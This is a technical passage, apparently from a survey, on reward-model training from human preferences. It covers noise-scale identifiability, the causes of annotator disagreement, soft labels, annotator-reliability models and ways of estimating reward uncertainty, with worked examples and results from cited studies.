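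The score $t=(\Delta-m)/b$ depends on the gap $\Delta$, the margin $m$ and the scale $b$. One comparison is not enough to find $b$, even if we know $t$ exactly. With a margin of 1, a gap of 2 and a scale of 1 give $t=1$, and so do a gap of 3 and a scale of 2. If the same pair instead appears with margins of 1 and 3, and the scores are 0.5 and $-0.5$ respectively, we can find both unknowns. The gap is the same in both comparisons, so subtracting the scores gives $2/b=1$, and the scale and the gap are both 2.

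Comparisons among three responses can also determine the scale $b$. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. The gaps cancel in $t_{AB}+t_{BC}-t_{AC}$, which leaves $-(1+1-1)/b$, so the scores determine $b$. But if the margin between A and C is 2, the margins cancel too and $b$ remains unknown.

Khorasani and colleagues prove the general rule. The scores determine the scale and all the gaps if and only if one cannot assign a number $h$ to each response such that every margin equals $h$ of the chosen response minus $h$ of the rejected one. If such numbers exist, replacing $b$ with $kb$ and each reward $r$ with $kr+(1-k)h$ leaves every score unchanged:

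$$\frac{k\Delta+(1-k)m-m}{kb}=\frac{\Delta-m}{b}.$$

Real datasets rarely meet the condition. In HelpSteer2, all but one of the 6,765 training prompts have a single pair of responses, and no prompt meets it. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts do. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but annotators report only which response they prefer and how strongly.

The practical method therefore pools information across prompts. Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and trained five pilot policies, each on four of the parts, with margins but a constant noise scale. They computed the implicit reward gap for every comparison using the pilot that had not been trained on its prompt. They then trained a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt, minimising the loss above with these gaps held fixed. They kept the scales between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric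 mean of 1, and penalised departures from 1. Finally, they froze the scales and trained the policy.

If a pilot's gap exceeds the margin by 1, the loss is 0.13 at a scale of 0.5 and 0.47 at a scale of 2. If the gap falls short by 1, the losses are 2.13 and 0.97. Prompts thus tend to get a large scale when the pilot's gaps fall short of the margins. Annotation noise could cause a shortfall, but so could a hard task, a vague prompt or a poorly trained pilot. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale need not equal the annotators' noise scale. In their example, two prompts have identical gaps and margins, and raising one scale and lowering the other still reduces the loss. Variation in the fitted scale therefore doesn't prove that the noise varies.

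Response length can also distort the scale, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. In a constructed example, two prompts have the same margins, reward per token and average length, but the prompt whose responses vary more in length gets the larger scale. The paper's best method removes this effect by dividing each response's log ratio by its number of tokens.

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, that method beat ordinary DPO on 65.3 per cent of 800 test prompts, counting ties as half. With a constant scale, the same method beat DPO on 56.6 per cent. The learned scale beat the constant one on 57.7 per cent (95 per cent interval 54.3 to 61.0). A Skywork reward model judged these comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-adjusted win rates against a fixed set of reference answers were 21.6 per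 cent with the learned scale, 17.8 with the constant one and 16.4 for DPO. Without length normalisation, the learned scale added only about one point on the HelpSteer3 prompts for this model, but about five for a one-billion-parameter model. All the main results come from one random seed, and the intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

The learned scale seems to improve the policy, but it could do so without measuring noise. Dividing by $b$ weakens the training signal near the margin on prompts where the pilots struggled, which may help regardless of why they struggled.

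Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strength labels predict agreement between annotators. In HelpSteer3, they set aside one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all chose the same response. The held-out annotator made that choice 96.4 per cent of the time when the others' preference was weak, and every time when it was strong. As Khorasani and colleagues note, either a larger reward gap or a smaller noise scale would produce the higher agreement for strong preferences, and the votes do not distinguish between the two.

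## When annotators disagree: random error, differing values and unclear tasks

A split vote among annotators has at least four possible causes, and even a correct noise scale doesn't identify which are responsible. The usual noise models assume independent errors and describe some of these causes much better than others.

Annotators make mistakes when they misread a sentence, click the wrong button or get tired. One such mistake doesn't affect anyone else's label or the same person's next one, so the assumption of independent errors fits these mistakes well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people with no preference between two responses still have to choose. Their choices may be just as random.

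Annotators also differ in stable ways. Some always want terse answers, while others want chatty ones. If each label comes from a new person chosen at random, a model that assumes independent errors still gives the right probabilities, because the differences between people then act as random variation. But if the same few people label many pairs, their errors are not independent.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the prompt is unclear. "Tell me about Mercury" could refer to the planet or the metal, and annotators who read it differently may each judge the responses correctly. A reward model that assumes independent errors can fit the resulting split, but it will treat the split as a matter of response quality, even though one more word in the prompt might have made the vote unanimous.

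Finally, annotators can share an error. Suppose 70 per cent of them prefer a fluent answer because they don't notice that its main claim is false, while the rest notice and choose the correct answer. With more annotators, the share of votes for the worse response approaches 70 per cent. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models cannot describe this, because in both, the better response wins more than half the time.

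### Two populations that vote alike

In population A, every annotator picks the first response 60 per cent of the time, at random. In population B, 60 per cent of annotators always pick the first response and the other 40 per cent always pick the second. In either population, two labels from different people agree with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
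| Labels favouring the first response | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two different people | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement between two labels from one person | 52% | 100% |

As in the earlier example of a 73 per cent preference, labels on a single pair can distinguish the two cases only if the same people judge the pair again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous choices determine the aggregate preference but not what the disagreement means. If ten people from population B judge the pair twice, all ten will repeat their choice, whereas ten people from population A would all do so only about once in 700 times.

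Real populations are likely to be mixtures. Let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator $i$ picks the first response, and let $q$ be its average over annotators. The variance of a label then has two parts:

$$q(1-q)=\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]+\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

The first part is randomness within a person and the second is difference between people. Since two labels from annotator $i$ disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, the first part is half the rate at which people contradict themselves. If $q=0.6$ and people contradict themselves 20 per cent of the time, the total variance of 0.24 consists of 0.10 from randomness within people and 0.14 from differences between them. Those differences may include different readings of the prompt, because someone who takes Mercury to be the planet will probably do so both times.

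Few preference datasets include repeated judgements by the same annotator, and the available evidence is thin. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, and tested its models only on the "much better" choices because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly with one another about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37), but no annotator's rating changed by more than one point when they saw the same pair in reverse order. However, judging similarity is different from choosing a preferred response, and people may partly remember their earlier answers.

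If the dataset records who gave each label, researchers can also identify an annotator's stable preferences without exact repeats. For example, someone who prefers the shorter response in 50 different pairs has shown a stable taste. *One for All* (2022) studies how many comparisons per user it takes to recover individual preferences, assuming that all users share one measure of distance between items.

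### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie or call their preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, counting the contested ones that the published version omits. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences in its helpfulness ratings.

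A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures do not rule out random error, because four annotators who each independently picked the better response 88 per cent of the time would split on about 40 per cent of pairs.

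The argument against random error therefore rests on the content of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160 per cent:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
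| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

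They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. That seems plausible for many of the pairs, but the method couldn't have shown the opposite, because its list of causes has no entry for annotators' mistakes. The last row covers errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. One response is also usually longer than the other, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can nearly always cite length. Without repeated labels, we don't know how many of these disagreements would persist if the same people labeled the pairs again.

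Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give smaller reward gaps to contested pairs. They trained eight-billion-parameter Llama models on either the majority's choice or every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it favoured an average winning probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58. Training on all labels made the model less confident in general, but both models still gave contested pairs gaps similar to those for pairs annotators agreed on.

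A further test used a small gap as the sign of a contested pair. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random contested pair looks more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The accuracies below are against individual annotators' labels:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
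| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-level classifier of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Bradley–Terry reward gaps separated contested pairs from agreed ones no better than chance. When the model trains on all labels, the loss favours smaller gaps on split votes, so it does not explain this failure. The model apparently could not predict from the text which new pairs would split the annotators. One possible reason is that contested pairs often contain conspicuous differences, such as a refusal next to a full answer, and a network may produce a large gap for any such difference.

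The two best detectors in the table used more than binary choices. The graded mean-and-variance model treats a perceived difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. These fixed cut-points set the scale of the variance, much as the anchor labels of Fang and colleagues do. The classifier predicts how many annotators would give each of the five ratings, and labels a response divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. Even with a score of 0.65, it ranks a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

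Replacing people with a language model as judge can hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge named a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1 per cent of those on which they agreed. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent.

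### Hidden context and the Borda count

An annotator's tastes and their reading of an unclear prompt can affect the label, but they are not inputs to the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. Its main result describes how the usual pairwise loss combines the labels when this information is missing.

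Assume that annotators compare every pair in a set of responses equally often, that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can give each response any reward. Let $p_{ik}$ be the share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $k$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{k\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_k)=\sum_{k\neq i}p_{ik}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response $i$ in one comparison with each of the others, and the right side is the number of wins the response actually gets on average. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank responses by their average win rate. This is the ranking produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter places below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the result also holds with a penalty on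 large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and B always beats C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The fitted reward is therefore 0.31 higher for B than for A, and the model predicts that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

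If the language model had never generated C, the same votes would have put A above B by 0.41. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were compared. Annotators can also exploit this. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and within a single pair the Borda count is the same as the majority vote.

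The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes and gain 1 unit of value when the assistant leaves the grant out, and the other 20 per cent gain 10 when it mentions the grant, then mentioning it is worth 2 units on average and leaving it out is worth 0.8. Yet a reward model trained with the usual loss scores leaving it out 1.39 higher.

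Training on ratings with squared error would rank the two answers by average value if users reported their gains on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Apart from some unusual cases, the pairwise loss does recover it when the deviations from each response's average value are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving less weight to extreme views can be an advantage, since a small group with very strong preferences may want something dangerous.

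Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, using either the mean-and-variance model or the categorical model from the previous section. The spread is meant to represent hidden context, so more data would not necessarily shrink it. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When they trained the mean-and-variance model on only one kind of label, its means accounted for 89 per cent (helpfulness) or 77 per cent (harmlessness) of the variance in rewards. When they trained it on both kinds without identifying which was which, the means accounted for 53 per cent.

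They then scored responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts. The categorical model preferred the harmful response for 32.1 per cent of prompts when they compared the means of the two distributions, and for 13.4 per cent when they compared the first percentiles. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

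This test favoured the method, because the hidden context was a clean division between two instructions. The method did much worse on ordinary disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' version, shown in the "choices only" row of the table above, barely beat guessing at finding contested pairs and lost more than ten points of accuracy.

### Soft labels

A majority label is the same whether six out of ten annotators prefer response A or all ten do. A soft label keeps the fraction, 0.6, as the target in the cross-entropy loss. Training on all ten votes separately is equivalent, because their average loss equals the loss for the soft label.

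The Bradley–Terry model assumes constant noise, so it can represent a split among annotators only as a smaller reward gap. A vote of 60 to 40 gives a gap of 0.41, whether the two answers are nearly identical or each has devoted supporters. Soft labels preserve the proportions of the vote, but policy training can then undo most of this. If both answers are equally probable under the reference model, the optimal policy favours the majority's choice by 1.5 to 1 at a KL coefficient of 1, which matches the vote, but by 7.6 to 1 at a coefficient of 0.2.

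A few votes also give a poor estimate of the population's preferences. If 60 per cent of the population prefer A to B, three random annotators will be unanimous 28 per cent of the time, and a majority of them will prefer B 35 per cent of the time. With five annotators, a majority will still prefer B 32 per cent of the time. If three of five annotators prefer A, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the population share runs from about 0.23 to 0.88.

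In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many annotations are needed to estimate the share of people who prefer one response to another. When the true share is between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on the share and the confidence level (75 or 95 per cent). They consider this too expensive and instead keep the pairs whose responses an initial reward model scores far apart. To check that these pairs have more consistent labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each, and its verdicts were more consistent where the score gap was large. But repeated verdicts from one judge measure that judge's randomness, not disagreement between people. In population B, each person would be perfectly consistent even on a pair that divides the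 population 60 to 40.

Developers who only want the average reward don't need a precise vote fraction for every pair. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so errors in the fractions cancel on average, and a network can pool single votes on many similar pairs. If developers can collect 10,000 labels, one vote on each of 10,000 pairs may well give the network more information about quality than ten votes on each of 1,000. Several votes per pair matter more when the network is large enough to memorise single labels, or when developers want to know which pairs people disagree about.

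### How many annotators

The best evidence on the number of annotators comes from natural language inference, a classification task in which annotators say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 judgements for each of 3,113 items, so researchers can train on a few judgements per item and compare the result with the rest. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on soft labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 annotators per item.

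The number of annotators needed depended on the purpose. About ten gave 87 to 95 per cent of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of votes, as measured by KL divergence. Ranking items by how much people disagreed took 20 to 50 annotators. A few votes are enough to estimate the share of the most popular answer roughly, but the amount of disagreement also depends on the less popular answers. Kohli expects this difference between the two purposes to hold elsewhere, but not the exact numbers. Preference labels with two options might need fewer votes than labels with three, because there is less to estimate.

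Label smoothing creates soft targets without extra votes by replacing every target of 1 with a value such as 0.9. It makes a model less confident about everything, so it doesn't identify which items are contested. In Kohli's experiments, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 with real soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels and between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing.

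Soft labels can help even when each item has few votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on three datasets. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32 per cent on images with 50 labels each, by 13 per cent on ChaosNLI, and by 16 per cent on politeness ratings with only 6.7 labels per item. (The abstract gives 32 per cent as the average, but that matches only the largest of the three reductions.) Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on ChaosNLI and hardly changed on the other two datasets.

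Some of the benefit in such experiments could come from correcting wrong labels, since asking more people can also change the majority label. To control for this, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new judgements per image for a set of digit images and trained models on either the new majority labels or soft labels from the same judgements. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, their strongest network was right 69.8 per cent of the time with majority labels and 73.7 or 74.7 per cent with soft labels, depending on how they weighted "unsure" answers. They consider better calibration on difficult images a larger benefit than this gain in accuracy.

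All of these experiments concern classification. For open-ended requests, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 prompts. These data are enough to test whether a reward model predicts disagreement, but 50 prompts are far too few to train one.

### Models of annotator reliability

The methods described so far count every annotator's vote equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for doctors who extract facts from medical records. It assumes that each question has an unknown true answer, and it estimates those answers together with each annotator's accuracy and bias, as the blog post *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* explains.

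It may seem odd that one can estimate accuracy without an answer key, but agreement contains the necessary information. In a simple version, annotator $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever answer is true, and errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of two others 58 per cent of the time, and those two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. The left side is then 0.16 for each pair that includes annotator 1 and 0.04 for the remaining pair, which gives $(2a_1-1)^2=0.16\times0.16/0.04=0.64$. If we assume that annotators do better than chance, annotator 1 is right 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. When annotator 1 votes for A and the others vote for B, the odds in favour of A are $\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2=4$.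 The model therefore assigns A a probability of 80 per cent, even though two of the three annotators voted for B.

The Bradley–Terry model can similarly include reliability by giving annotator $j$ a reliability $\gamma_j$ and setting the probability of preferring A to $\sigma(\gamma_j\Delta)$. At a reward gap of $\Delta = 2$, an annotator with reliability 1 chooses A 88 per cent of the time, and one with reliability 0.2 does so 60 per cent of the time. As with noise scales, comparisons determine reliabilities only up to a common factor.

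Shared errors undermine any estimate based on agreement. Suppose the two weaker annotators are still 60 per cent accurate but have the same misconceptions, so they always give the same answer. The equations now put their accuracy at 100 per cent and the expert's at 58 per cent. The model then always adopts the weaker annotators' answer, even when it is wrong.

Information from outside the votes can help here. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a version of Bradley–Terry that accounts for how well an annotator's knowledge and judgement let them express their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, this produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. Developers could get this information by testing annotators on questions with known answers, separately for each subject, because someone who is unreliable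 on tax law may be an excellent judge of tone.

Critics object that reliability models treat minorities as mistaken. If the two groups in population B vote together on half of all pairs and against each other on the other half, a model with one accuracy per person fits the data best by treating the larger group as always right and the smaller group as right half the time. A vote with an accuracy of one half carries no information, so the model ignores the smaller group. Simple majority voting has a milder form of the problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), who showed that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

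Sometimes developers decide what counts as a mistake before fitting any model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen et al., 2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and removes them. It counts variation as genuine disagreement only if the preferred response stays the same, for instance when one annotator rates the two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". A stable 60 to 40 split over which response is better would not count as genuine disagreement.

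Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, addresses the objection. It extends the idea behind Dawid and Skene's model by allowing more than one set of true answers. The model infers which annotators belong together and estimates accuracy within each group. In the example, it would find two groups whose members are all perfectly accurate by their own group's standard. Careless annotators would look different, because they disagree with one another as well as with the majority. Such a model requires many labels from each person and a record of who gave each label.

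The reply works for differences in taste, but people who share a misconception also agree with one another, so a model of this kind would treat them as another culture. Telling the two apart requires checking the facts. Once a model has found two groups with different values, a developer must still decide how much weight each gets in the reward. More accurate estimates of who believes what would inform that decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a collective decision and proposes judging the rules for combining labels by the standards of social choice theory, which studies voting.

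## Estimating what the reward model does not know

Many reward functions fit the same judgements about equally well, so the fitted rewards would be uncertain even if developers knew exactly why annotators disagree. Nobody can list all these functions, so developers estimate how much they differ by training several reward models and comparing them, randomly perturbing a single model, or calculating how tightly the data constrain its weights.

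A small case with a known answer helps in judging these methods. Suppose 100 independent annotators compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the total loss at its minimum. Each comparison adds $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ to $H$, so $H$ is 21 and the standard error is 0.22. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 0.42 to 1.28, which corresponds to between 60 and 78 per cent of annotators preferring A.

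### Training several reward models

An ensemble has $K$ members, each of which gives a response its own reward $r_k(x,y)$. Developers use the average as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k(x,y),\qquad \text{spread}(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

The members of an ensemble usually train on the same data with the same settings and differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples. For A and B, the loss has a single minimum, so every member would end at 0.85 wherever it starts, and the spread would be zero. That spread does not reflect the possibility that another 100 annotators would have voted 64 to 36.

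Ensemble members trained from different seeds do disagree about rewards that the data don't determine. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, length and accuracy, and response A exceeds response B by one unit on both. Comparisons of A and B then determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.85. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. If the initial weights are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the members' final weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.71, and so do their predicted reward differences for two responses that differ only by one unit of length.

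Bootstrapping captures the sampling noise that varying the seed misses. Each member trains on $n$ comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from the original $n$, so it uses about 63 per cent of them, some more than once. For A and B, the number of votes for A has a standard deviation of 4.6 across samples, and the fitted gap has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is correct. On the pair that differs only in length, the spread of the bootstrapped members is just 0.11 if they all start from the same weights, but 0.72 if the seed varies too. *RewardUQ* lists Lou and colleagues and Gleave and Irving among those who bootstrapped their reward models. Resampling single comparisons assumes that they are independent, so if a few annotators supplied most of the labels, a developer should resample annotators instead.

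A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the spread in rewards. If the members' rewards are Gaussian and their measured standard deviation is 1, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 with five members, and from 0.8 to 1.5 with twenty.

One can also measure disagreement by counting how many members favour each response. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this for control tasks, not language models, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that different seeds were enough to produce diverse reward functions. They measured disagreement about a comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of members that favour A. This is 0.25 when the members split evenly and 0 when they all agree. It ignores the size of the gaps, so two members with gaps of 0.1 and $-0.1$ count as disagreeing completely, while two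 with gaps of 0.1 and 6 count as agreeing.

### Offsets that mean nothing

Counting votes has an advantage over the standard deviation because it only compares each member's two rewards with each other. The standard deviation compares rewards across members. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing across members is a problem because the pairwise loss allows each member's rewards to have a different zero point for each prompt.

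Suppose one member gives A and B rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them $-1$ and $-2$. Both have a gap of 1 and predict the same preference probability, but the spread is 2.8 for each response. Some cautious methods take the minimum or the median across members, which has the same problem. The minimum always comes from the second member, whatever the responses are like.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offsets by adding a small penalty to the loss for each comparison,

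$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\eta$ a small positive number. Since a constant affects nothing else in the loss, even a tiny $\eta$ favours rewards that sum to zero within each pair. Both members in the example would then give A 0.5 and B $-0.5$, and the spread would be zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Members trained on ratings of single responses don't need it, because the rating scale fixes their zero.

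The penalty applies only to training pairs, so offsets may return on unfamiliar prompts. Subtracting each member's average reward over several responses to the same prompt removes the offsets more directly. Neither method corrects differences in scale. Unanimous labels set no upper limit on the reward gap between two responses, so a member that trained for longer may have larger gaps everywhere, which will look like disagreement about every response.

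### Sharing most of the network

A full ensemble of $K$ reward models needs $K$ times the storage and compute of one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that a reward model built on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, takes up 9.34 GB on disk and needed 51 hours of training on four GPUs. Ten of them would take up about 90 GB and need about 510 hours on the same hardware. Most methods therefore share most of the network between ensemble members.

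The ensembles that need the least compute share everything except the head, the small part that turns the network's internal representation into a reward. *RewardUQ* freezes the language model and trains 20 heads on this representation. Each head is a network with two layers of 128 units. If the representation has 2,048 numbers, a head has about 280,000 weights, so all 20 together are tiny compared with the language model. Scoring a response takes one pass through the language model and a much quicker pass through each head.

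Because the heads share so much, they could easily converge on the same function. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. In the example with length and accuracy, ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, would eventually give every member the same two weights, both about 0.42, and remove the disagreement about length. The penalty instead pulls each member towards its own starting point, which keeps the members different where the data have little influence.

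Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ in more than the head. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 66,000 parameters instead of 4.2 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight such adapters, each with its own linear head. Because the adapters change every layer, the members can learn different features, but scoring a response takes a separate pass through the language model for each member.

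Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. The Monte Carlo version also does this during scoring. It scores the same response $K$ times, each with a different random selection, called a mask, and uses the standard deviation of the $K$ rewards as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* tests this method on policies trained with DPO, with 20 masks applied just before the layer that predicts tokens. Each mask gives the response a different probability and so a different implicit reward.

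The case of A and B shows a weakness of this method. Suppose a single feature separates the two responses and training drops it 10 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.85 when the feature survives and 0 when it does not, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25. This is close to the correct 0.22, but only by coincidence. A dropout rate of 1 per cent would give 0.08. With 10,000 comparisons split 7,000 to 3,000, the 10 per cent rate would still give 0.25, although the correct value falls to 0.022. A large network spreads each reward over many features, so its results should be less crude, but the dropout rate still directly affects the standard deviation and a developer has to tune it.

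| Method | Training | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $K$ complete models | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble of heads | $K$ heads on one frozen model | One full pass, then $K$ heads |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | $K$ adapters on one frozen model | $K$ full passes |
| Dropout before the last layer | One model | One full pass, then the last layer $K$ times |

### A Bayesian last layer

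Instead of retraining a model to see how the rewards vary, one can calculate how much they could vary. The usual method treats the network's internal representation $z$ of a prompt and response as fixed, and the reward as a weighted sum $r=\theta^\top z$. Before any data arrive, it assumes that the weights $\theta$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Bayes' rule makes the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, proportional to the likelihood times this prior. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

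$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,\qquad d_i=z_i^+-z_i^-,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$.

This posterior has no simple form, so the Laplace approximation replaces $L$ with the quadratic function that matches it most closely at its minimum, $\hat\theta$. The slope there is zero, which leaves

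$$L(\theta)\approx L(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of $L$:

$$H=\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad w_i=\sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top d_i)\big).$$

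The standard deviation of a reward is then $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, and that of a reward gap is $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1}d}$.

The example with A and B has one weight, and every $d_i$ has size 1. If the prior is very weak, $H$ is 21 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which is correct. In the example with length and accuracy, a prior variance of 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.72 for a pair that differs only in length. The ensemble that varied both seeds and samples gave the same standard deviation because its starting weights had the same distribution as this prior.

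The weight $w_i$ measures how much information one comparison provides about the gap. It is largest, at 0.25, when the fitted model assigns both outcomes equal probability, and falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. It would take about 63,000 comparisons to estimate a gap of 8 as precisely as 100 comparisons estimate a gap of 0.85.

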